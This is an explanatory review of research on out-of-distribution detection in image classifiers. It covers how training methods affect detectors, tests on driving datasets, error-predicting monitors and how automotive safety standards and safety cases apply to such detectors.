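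Krumpl and colleagues measured the last-layer features of four networks on ImageNet test images. On average, the feature vectors of the standard network were 2.91 times as long as those of the TorchVision 2 network, compared with 2.22 times for MixUp and 1.40 times for CutMix. The total variance of the features followed the same order, at 4.20, 2.39 and 1.34 times that of the TorchVision 2 network. The share of features close to zero was about a hundred times as high in the TorchVision 2 network as in the standard one.

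This compression, as the researchers call it, concerns the size of the features more than the number of directions they occupy. By the researchers' own measure, TorchVision 2 used about twice as many effective dimensions as the standard network, while MixUp and CutMix used fewer.

The highest logits of inliers and outliers overlapped more in the networks with smaller features. In a test on photographs of plants outside the ImageNet classes, using the highest logit as the score gave an FPR95 of 30.6% for the standard network, 57.7% for MixUp, 70.9% for CutMix and 77.5% for TorchVision 2. The paper does not say which group counts as positive, so these are either false rejection rates or outlier acceptance rates. Under either reading, the other three networks did much worse than the standard one.

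The error rate of ReAct, a detector that clips unusually high feature values before it calculates the energy, rose even more in the same test, from 16.8% to 88.6%. ReAct relies on a pattern that Sun and colleagues had observed in standard networks, where the average feature values are nearly constant for inliers but more variable for outliers. This pattern changed progressively from MixUp to CutMix to TorchVision 2.

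Krumpl and colleagues found that performance declined markedly at high accuracy for ReAct and SCALE, which both reshape the features. Other detectors were much less sensitive to training. The decline was negligible for GRAM and for GEN, a score based on the whole set of softmax probabilities. There was no decline for KLM, which also uses those probabilities.

KLM was stable but among the weaker methods on average. Despite its steep decline, SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.15 out of 21), followed by GRAM (6.54). Many detectors had their best or nearly best result on the standard network, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. For a network trained with a modern recipe, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as the nearest-neighbour score and GRAM, or testing the particular network separately.

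They also divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of outlier accounted for 34%, the combination of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. Nearly every detector has difficulty with the outliers that most resemble ImageNet classes. When they excluded these outliers, the combination's share rose to about a third. An engineer therefore can't pick the network and the detector separately by their average scores.

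### Why the studies disagree

Accuracy varied for different reasons in these comparisons. In the ImageNet test by Vaze and colleagues, it varied mainly because the networks had different architectures and sizes. In the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, it could vary only because of differences in training, and some of the training changed the numbers that detectors rely on. The positive correlation in the first is therefore compatible with the negative one in the second.

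The length of feature vectors may connect the two results. As Vaze's group trained their small network on CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown classes. They explain that longer features reduce the loss on pictures the network classifies correctly, while shorter features reduce it on pictures the network is unsure about. A stronger classifier should then separate the two groups by length. But MixUp and CutMix penalise a network for being certain about a blended picture, so it has less reason to produce long features. The shorter feature vectors measured above fit this explanation, but it remains a conjecture.

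The choice of outliers can't be the whole reason for the conflict. Krumpl and colleagues used eight outlier sets, including the hard ImageNet set from the earlier study, and they saw the rise and fall in all four categories of outlier.

Augmentation improved detection in one study and is suspected of harming it in the other, but the two findings mostly involve different kinds of augmentation. RandAugment raised AUROC by about 2 points on Tiny ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 trained with it was within half a point of the standard network. AugMix and AutoAugment did no harm either. The large losses came from methods that mix the labels as well as the pictures. Even mixing may be harmless in moderation. RegMixup, which adds blended pictures to ordinary training instead of replacing it, had a mean AUROC of 88.1%, 4 points above MixUp.

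The evidence against label smoothing is weaker. Label smoothing clearly raised AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, and Krumpl and colleagues examined it only as part of TorchVision 2, so their results can't show whether it contributed to the decline. The number of classes may also matter, because the Tiny ImageNet network had 20 and the TorchVision 2 network had 1,000.

The networks also had different starting points. The small Tiny ImageNet network began at 64% accuracy on only 20 classes, so it had much to learn that could help with both tasks, whereas the standard ResNet-50 was already well trained. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition*, later reported a negative correlation on large benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this study covered only highly optimised networks and so missed the rise at lower accuracy.

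### Outliers or doubtful predictions?

As with label noise, AUROC could rise with accuracy merely because the network misclassifies fewer inliers. To test this, Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified inliers. They also measured how well each detector separated the two groups from each other.

| Detector | Correct inliers against outliers (%) | Incorrect inliers against outliers (%) | Correct against incorrect inliers (%) |
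|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

MSP mostly detects doubtful predictions. It separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well as it separates outliers from correctly classified inliers, but it is much worse at separating outliers from misclassified inliers. GRAM detects outliers equally well whether or not the classifier got the inliers right, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

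A car that used only GRAM would therefore accept misclassified signs as readily as correctly classified ones, while a car that used MSP would reject many misclassified signs but treat them as foreign objects. This supports Franc and colleagues' proposal to combine two scores, one for the risk of a wrong label and one for unfamiliarity.

MSP does more than find mistakes, since 67.7% is well above chance. In the label-noise experiments of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, its median was only about 50%. For the standard ResNet-50, all 21 detectors separated misclassified inliers from outliers significantly better than chance.

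The changing number of mistakes also explains little of the rise and fall. If MSP kept its average AUROC of 90.7% for correct inliers and 67.7% for incorrect ones, raising accuracy from 54.6% to 76.2% would add 5 points to its overall AUROC, and raising it further to 80.9% would add 1 point. But the mean AUROC over all detectors rose by 18 points between the least accurate network and the standard one, then fell by 15 points for TorchVision 2. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall for both correct and incorrect inliers.

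In the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, each detector performed about equally well on correctly and incorrectly classified inliers. This makes MSP less useful for catching mistakes, because it relies on a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The results above come mostly from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them. The transformers, trained on ImageNet alone, were more accurate but no better at detecting outliers. Detectors that reshape features lost much of their advantage, while the performance of those based on distances and statistics declined less.

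Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked which detectors suit which network. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, and fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a variant of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with three training losses. They sorted the outlier sets into near, middle and far groups by distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For each group, they looked for sets of detectors that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best-performing one.

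Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at finding misclassified inliers in both architectures. For outliers, the best scores depended on the architecture. In the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on distant ones. In the transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of an image's features the main directions of the training data don't explain.

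These differences varied with the degree of neural collapse, the late-training pattern in which the features of each class gather around one point. In more collapsed networks, detectors that measure distances to class centres or class boundaries did better than those based on gradients or on the overall shape of the training data, and the reverse was true in less collapsed networks. The correlation between the networks' geometry and the ranking of detectors ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the training loss.

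Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict good detectors for a new network without showing the network any outliers. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which detectors were competitive for VGG-13 from eight measures of collapse on the training data. They then applied the model unchanged to ResNet-18 networks to produce a shortlist for each. The best detector on the shortlist came closer to the best detector overall than any single fixed choice did, reducing the average shortfall by 55–80%.

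This measure overstates the shortlist's value, because an engineer without outliers to test on would not know which of its detectors was best. The result is still useful because measurements of the features narrow the choice of detector, which accuracy does little to help with. The association between geometry and ranking also remained after the researchers controlled for performance on inliers.

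### What these comparisons can say about overfitting

Detection can decline during the training of every network even if the more accurate finished networks are better detectors. Here are invented results for three networks of different sizes, each saved at two moments:

| Network | Accuracy, epoch 100 → 200 (%) | AUROC, epoch 100 → 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 → 91 | 88 → 86 |
| Medium | 93 → 94 | 91 → 89 |
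| Large | 95 → 96 | 94 → 92 |

Accuracy and AUROC would have a near-perfect positive correlation across the finished networks. Yet each network lost 2 points of AUROC in the second half of its training while gaining accuracy. An engineer could use the correlation to choose among the three networks, but anyone who used it to decide how long to train one would train past the point of best AUROC. The correlation of 0.99 among ResNets is therefore compatible with the late declines that Cheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues observed.

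A few results address the question more directly because they compare shorter and longer training. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, going from 200 to 600 epochs raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.5% and AUROC from 76.6% to 78.2%. Tajwar and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC fell on CIFAR-10 when training continued beyond 200 epochs. RandAugment may explain the difference, since a network that receives a new variation of each picture in every epoch can't easily memorise individual pictures. The two restarts of the learning rate may also have contributed.

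Two series among the 56 ResNet-50s each include networks trained for different numbers of epochs. PixMix, an augmentation method, reached an accuracy of 77.4% and a mean AUROC of 88.1% after 90 epochs, and 78.2% and 87.3% after 180. This looks like detection overfitting, but with one network at each length, a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence. With MoCo v3, which learns features without labels, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.6% and AUROC from 84.1% to 85.6% between 100 and 1,000 epochs. The longer training did not fit the labels, so we can't learn much from it about memorising them.

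The decline among the most accurate ResNet-50s may even come from efforts to prevent overfitting. MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing are meant to stop a network from fitting its training pictures too closely. The resulting networks were not overconfident. Krumpl and colleagues report an average gap of 41 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for TorchVision 2, compared with 4 points for the standard network. TorchVision 2 had an accuracy of 81%, and no probability exceeds 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those 41 points, and the network must have been mainly underconfident. Its poor detection suggests that some remedies for overfitting can make detection worse, so an engineer who adopts one to improve accuracy should test the detector again.

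## Tests on road scenes and other safety-critical images

Most experiments on overfitting and outlier detection use photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. A frame from a road camera can have 2,000 times as many pixels and show dozens of objects. A network for road scenes usually labels every pixel or draws a box around each object instead of naming the whole picture. Henriksson moved from small pictures to road scenes during his doctorate, and he reports that the detectors did not always transfer and often needed significant tuning. Inliers and outliers came from clearly different sources in the small pictures, but the detectors' scores for the two became increasingly similar as the images became more realistic.

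Road scenes also vary in more ways than are tested by checking whether a CIFAR-10 detector rejects house numbers, which covers only new classes. Besides new classes and changes in light or weather, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists known objects with unusual features, such as a car with a large bullbar.

### Three networks on unfamiliar streets

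*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* tests changes of place and camera, with no new classes. Henriksson's group used three networks that assign each pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes. They were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one built on the small MobileNet-v2 and the other on the larger ResNet-101. All three had already been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in German cities. The unfamiliar scenes came from KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe), A2D2 (south-east Germany) and BDD100K (the United States and Israel).

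The detector scores each pixel by the Mahalanobis distance between its 19 output probabilities and the typical probabilities for the predicted class. The researchers estimated these typical probabilities from up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class. Because the detector starts from the softmax output, it cannot use the overall level of the logits.

The study defines risk as one minus the intersection over union (IoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels correctly labeled as that class, divided by the number that belong to the class or are labeled as it. If a network correctly labels 80 of 100 sign pixels and also labels 20 other pixels as "sign", the IoU is 80/120, or 67%, and the risk is 33%.

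The table uses the study's example limits of 15% risk and 50% coverage. Each cell gives the risk without a detector, followed by the share of pixels the system still labels when the detector lowers the risk to 15%.

| Images | PSPNet (%) | DeepLab, MobileNet (%) | DeepLab, ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 17.5 / 99.2 | 20.0 / 98.2 | 19.1 / 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, larger part | 25.6 / 94.6 | 28.3 / 62.2 | 23.9 / 98.3 |
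| KITTI-360, smaller part | 27.2 / 86.2 | 29.1 / 46.4 | 25.3 / 93.5 |
| A2D2 | 40.6 / 0.3 | 47.2 / under 0.1 | 31.2 / 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 53.1 / 0.1 | 52.4 / 0.1 | 42.6 / 0.6 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9 / 0.2 | 58.0 / under 0.1 | 42.7 / 0.1 |

On KITTI-360, the detector made two of the networks usable with little downside. On A2D2, the ResNet version of DeepLab just missed the requirement, with a risk of 15.24% at 50% coverage, meaning that it labelled half of the pixels. On BDD100K, the same network had a risk of 28.6% at that coverage, and the other two did worse.

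The ResNet version cuts its risk from 23.9% to 15% by rejecting 1.7% of the pixels. A drop this large is possible because the risk is not the share of mislabelled pixels. The networks' Cityscapes scores match their published averages over the 19 classes, in which traffic lights count as much as the road surface, so rejecting a few doubtful pixels from rare classes can lower the risk considerably.

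The coverage figures are optimistic because the researchers varied the threshold separately for each image, between the smallest and largest distance in that image. They say that this is infeasible in a running system and shows the detector's best possible performance. A car would need a threshold chosen in advance, and the share of pixels it rejected could then differ greatly from one scene to the next.

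The study also cannot separate the effects of place, camera and labelling. Henriksson concludes in his thesis that consistent labelling matters more than where or how people collect the images. The results on KITTI-360, whose labelling follows that of Cityscapes, support this. But all three networks failed on BDD100K, even though its classes match those of the Cityscapes benchmark exactly. Many BDD100K pictures have a different camera angle, which may matter more.

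Accuracy on familiar images was again a poor guide. PSPNet had the lowest risk on Cityscapes, by about a point and a half, but the ResNet version of DeepLab did better on every other image set. On the American scenes, its risk was about 10 points lower than PSPNet's, and its AUROC was 73% against 63%. (AUROC here seems to measure how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones.)

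Chen and Wang (2025) tested an object-detection network on simulated streets, where they could control the scene, but not on real roads. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, they measured how far the network's hidden features lay from those of its training scenes. The network generally located objects less accurately as this distance grew. Animal pictures unrelated to the street scenes stood out clearly, but an animal on an otherwise ordinary road would be a harder test.

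### From a risk-coverage curve to a safety requirement

A safety engineer starts from hazards, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and derives safety goals from them. The goals lead to requirements on the whole vehicle and then on its parts. Henriksson uses the risk-coverage curve to connect the last of these steps to numbers that a network's developers can measure. He gives three example requirements:

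1. The IoU must reach 95% for objects within 80 metres.
2. The network must label at least 50% of the input for which the system is designed.
3. In 99% of one-second sequences of ten frames, the IoU may fall below 80% in at most two frames.

Without a detector, PSPNet fails the first requirement and passes the second. When the threshold is tightened until the risk reaches 5%, coverage falls to 62% and the network passes both. The third requirement could not be tested because the data set had no labels for consecutive frames.

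The curve also shows that rejecting about a quarter of the pixels halves the risk, from 12% to 6%, but lowering it by one more point means rejecting roughly another 13% of the pixels. If the first requirement were an IoU of 98%, no threshold would be strict enough. The engineers would then have to relax the requirement, improve the network with more training or restrict the conditions in which the car may use it.

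Henriksson draws this curve from Cityscapes training images, so it is unsuitable as evidence for a real system. PSPNet's risk is 13.8% on those images and 17.5% on the validation images. If a network had memorised all its training images, its risk on them would be close to zero and the curve would satisfy almost any requirement. Engineers should draw the curve from images not used in training.

The curve also matches the requirements only loosely, because the first requirement concerns objects within 80 metres, while the curve averages over everything in the scene. A coverage of 62% could mean that the detector rejects blurred edges all over the image, or that it rejects a whole pedestrian. Henriksson stresses that his requirements are for research only and that each application needs its own.

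### A second network that predicts errors

A monitor is a component that rejects unsafe predictions while the system is running. Some monitors are built to detect the classifier's mistakes directly. At a 2022 workshop, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues presented one for traffic-sign classifiers in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*. Their base classifier recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 90.5% accuracy. They ran a trained classifier on labelled pictures not used in its training and recorded its loss on each. They then trained a second network to predict, from the picture alone, whether that loss would exceed a threshold.

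If the classifier picks the wrong class, the true class has a probability $p$ below one half, so the loss, $-\log p$, must be above 0.693. Any loss threshold below 0.693 therefore marks every mistake for rejection, including overconfident ones that a confidence threshold would miss. It also marks some correct predictions made with low confidence.

The monitor needs pictures the classifier wasn't trained on, because fitting the training data closely reduces the classifier's errors on that data and may hide its weak points. Scholz and colleagues set aside about 20% of the traffic-sign training pictures for the monitor. The training pictures came from video sequences, and if frames of the same physical sign ended up in both parts, the monitor's pictures would be less new to the classifier than they seem.

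According to the study, the method reduces the error rate by up to a factor of ten while rejecting some of the inputs. The study also tested it on a second image set, small pictures of clothing. With a loss threshold of 0.1, the monitor rejected 37% of 10,000 test pictures, and the error rate fell from 12.0% to 3.3%. The classifier would have labelled about 2,700 of the 3,700 rejected pictures correctly. Rejection rates also varied widely by type of clothing, as the monitor accepted 88% of ankle boots but only 11% of coats. These figures follow from the published tables of correct and incorrect answers. A traffic-sign monitor with the same fault could cause a car to miss most signs of one kind even though its average error rate was very low.

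### Should a monitor catch outliers or errors?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should catch the classifier's errors and that outlier detection is only a substitute for this. The two tasks differ because a good outlier detector accepts inliers that the classifier mislabels and rejects altered pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

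They also consider "outlier" too vague a term. When they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no obvious step at which the pictures stop being inliers. It is much easier to determine whether the network labels a picture correctly, at least in a labelled test set.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as inliers. Each was paired with three sets of new classes, three kinds of altered picture (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three kinds of adversarial picture, altered to mislead the network. With two networks for each set of inliers, this made 54 scenarios.

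Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect outlier detector using the true inlier and outlier labels. In the scenarios with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the classifier also mislabelled some inliers. With altered and adversarial pictures, it missed even more errors and also rejected many pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

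The share of errors that an outlier detector misses depends heavily on how common outliers are. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of inliers correctly, and the test contains 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers, which are pictures of new classes. The classifier mislabels 500 inliers and all 10,000 outliers, so a perfect outlier detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are outliers, the classifier mislabels 495 inliers and 100 outliers, and the same detector catches 17% of the errors. Outliers are rarer on the road than in the benchmark, so the case against relying on outlier detection alone is stronger there.

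A second experiment compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios. The ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in catching outliers. The other five methods used the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which an engineer could not find without labelled examples of failures. The scenarios also share networks and inliers, so the statistical tests overstate the amount of independent evidence. Even so, an engineer who wants to catch errors should not choose a monitor by its outlier results.

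In the third experiment, Guérin and colleagues set up the monitor without the training pictures that the classifier had misclassified, but did not retrain the classifier. Outside-the-Box records the range of every feature over the training pictures of a class and rejects a new picture that falls outside these ranges. One odd training picture can widen them considerably. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and many of these lay far from the rest of their class in a two-dimensional map of the features. With the misclassified pictures left out, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, averaged over the 54 scenarios. Precision, the share of rejected pictures that were errors, stayed at 68% on average, although a paired test showed a slight decline.

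This remedy depends on how closely the classifier fits its training data. If the classifier labels all 50,000 training pictures correctly, even if it has only memorised the odd ones, an engineer cannot find pictures to remove by looking for training errors. The odd pictures might still widen the ranges. Guérin and colleagues did not test this.

### What classifiers do not learn about unknown objects

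Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors based on logits measure uncertainty about which known class to choose, while those based on features measure whether an image's learned features are unusual. An unknown object need not produce either uncertainty or unusual features. They trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. This task did not require learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

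The opposite error also occurs. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues tested how well such pictures could be told apart from outliers, AUROC was only about 60%. They also tested logit-based detectors on 14 ImageNet networks. When set to accept 95% of inliers, the detectors accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

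To estimate how much information the features contain, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of inliers and outliers. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC stayed more than 5 points below 100% on outliers similar to ImageNet classes. They call this gap irreducible for any detector that uses the same features, but a non-linear detector could find differences that a linear one misses. A more useful result in practice is that keeping only the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, although the best directions for one outlier set made detection worse on others.

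One popular remedy, outlier exposure, is to show the network some outliers during training. It adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled inliers. The second term trains the network to have low confidence on the outliers $x'$, because the target $u$ gives every class the same probability. The constant $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight.

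Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using pictures from other classes as the outliers. The second network was better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy was lower than the first network's on ordinary inliers, and more than 10% lower on known classes under changed conditions. Accuracy depends only on which class is ranked first, so the extra training must also have changed some of those rankings, not just lowered confidence. A car with such a network might be better at rejecting a kangaroo as unknown but worse at recognising a pedestrian in fog.

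Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect representative examples for driving, where the unknown object may be different every time.

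### Why unknown objects still need a detector

Neither critique removes the need to reject unknown objects. Guérin and colleagues accept that a classifier cannot correctly label an object from a new class, as do Li and colleagues. Rejecting every image of a new class therefore never discards a correct answer, and the perfect outlier detector had 100% precision in the new-class scenarios.

The critiques are more convincing for changed conditions, where the classifier may still label the image correctly. Training on more pictures of fog may help it recognise a foggy stop sign, but a classifier trained only on pictures of signs cannot label a deer correctly, however many it is trained on. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide whether a network should cope with a change or detect it.

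Counting all errors together, as Guérin and colleagues propose, can hide a failure on unknown objects. The earlier example had 495 errors on inliers and 100 on outliers. A monitor that catches 80% of the inlier errors and none of the outliers catches 67% of all errors, while one that catches 40% of the inlier errors and 95% of the outliers catches only 49%. The first monitor catches more errors overall but lets every unknown object through. Engineers therefore need separate figures for mislabelled inliers, altered pictures and new classes.

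The experiment with cats and dogs also does not show whether another component could detect the unknown object. A car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Henriksson suggests combining camera networks with radar or laser scans to map which parts of the road are free. Such a map does not depend on what the classifier has learned about its classes.

### Overfitting in these studies

None of these studies varies overfitting. The study of driving datasets uses one finished version of each network, and Guérin and colleagues also use finished networks. Scholz and colleagues train one base classifier for each image set, and Chen and Wang test a single type of object detector. Li and colleagues vary the training loss, the size of the network and the amount of data, but do not compare earlier and later stages of the same training run.

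On several image sets, Henriksson's group found that PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, which means that the detector was removing good predictions faster than bad ones. They take this as a sign of overfitting and overconfidence, but the change of camera or scenery could also have moved correct predictions away from the typical training values. Testing several checkpoints of PSPNet on the same scenes would help to separate these explanations.

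The closest experiment to a test of fit changed the detector and kept the classifier the same. Li and colleagues described the features of ImageNet pictures with one Gaussian cloud per class, as the Mahalanobis distance does. They then made this description less accurate by gradually replacing the measured shapes of the clouds with a simple round shape. Detection improved with every step. A closer fit to inliers can therefore make a detector worse.

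### What automotive standards ask

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. According to an analysis that Henriksson cites, about two thirds of the standard's software techniques for the most serious hazards do not suit machine learning or would need adapting. One such technique is to corrupt a value in the program and observe what happens, but corrupting one weight in a network with millions of them reveals little.

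ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It was published as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. Dense fog may be a known unsafe scenario for a camera, while an unusual load falling from a lorry is an unknown one if nobody has thought of it. The aim is to discover unknown unsafe scenarios and then reduce the risk of the known ones by improving the system, restricting its use or adding a backup.

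Henriksson counts 103 methods in the standard. Of these, 47 help to find weaknesses and foreseeable misuse, and 56 help to verify the system and assess the remaining risk. He says the standard gives guidance on which methods to apply, while his own work describes how to use one of them, outlier detection.

A detector can help with both known and unknown unsafe scenarios, but the evidence for them differs. Engineers can photograph fog and fallen loads and measure how often the detector accepts the pictures, which makes these scenarios known. They can only assume that the same acceptance rate applies to scenarios nobody has imagined, and experiments by Shafaei and colleagues showed that a detector can do much worse on a new set of outliers.

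Detectors can also help find unknown scenarios. Henriksson describes a "shadow mode", in which the detector runs in test vehicles and flags scenes far from the training data as possible new test cases. A false rejection then takes up some of a reviewer's time but does not make the car brake, so the threshold can be much stricter than in normal driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Henriksson wrote in 2023 that neither it nor ISO 21448 explained how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. His criticism of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns a draft, because ISO did not publish the document until December 2024.

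A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AMLAS, a guidance document from 2021, describes how to build one for a machine-learning component, from the safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment. Henriksson and colleagues followed AMLAS for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, with an outlier detector as one of the safety measures. They completed the safety case, but only for a simulator and a narrow range of driving conditions.

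### Evidence after retraining

Retraining the classifier makes the detector's settings and measured error rates out of date. A safety case should therefore treat the classifier's weights, the detector's settings and the threshold as one version, and require new tests when any of them changes.

Keeping the same threshold after further training can be especially misleading. Suppose a system rejects pictures with a maximum softmax probability below 80%, and further training makes the classifier more confident about everything. The system then rejects fewer inliers, which looks like an improvement, but it may also accept more outliers. Engineers have to reset the threshold using inliers that the new version has not seen, and then measure both error rates.

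The number of outliers in a test limits what engineers can conclude from it. If a detector accepts none of 300 independent outliers, they can be 95% confident that it accepts no more than about 1% of outliers of that kind. Three hundred consecutive frames of the same kangaroo would provide much weaker evidence, because the detector is likely to respond similarly to all of them. Engineers also should not have used the test outliers to choose which version of the detector to release.

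Separate results for each hazard matter too. Suppose the old version accepts 4% of animals and 12% of fallen loads, and the new one accepts 9% and 5%. With equal numbers of each, the average falls from 8% to 7%. But if animals are more common than fallen loads on the roads where the car will drive, the update could still increase the danger.

The number of networks evaluators need to test depends on what they want to claim. To approve one particular network, they can test that network thoroughly. To claim that a training procedure reliably produces safe detectors, they need to test networks from several complete training runs, because networks with almost the same accuracy can differ by 10 points or more in AUROC. A single good result would not justify releasing the next retrained version without testing it.
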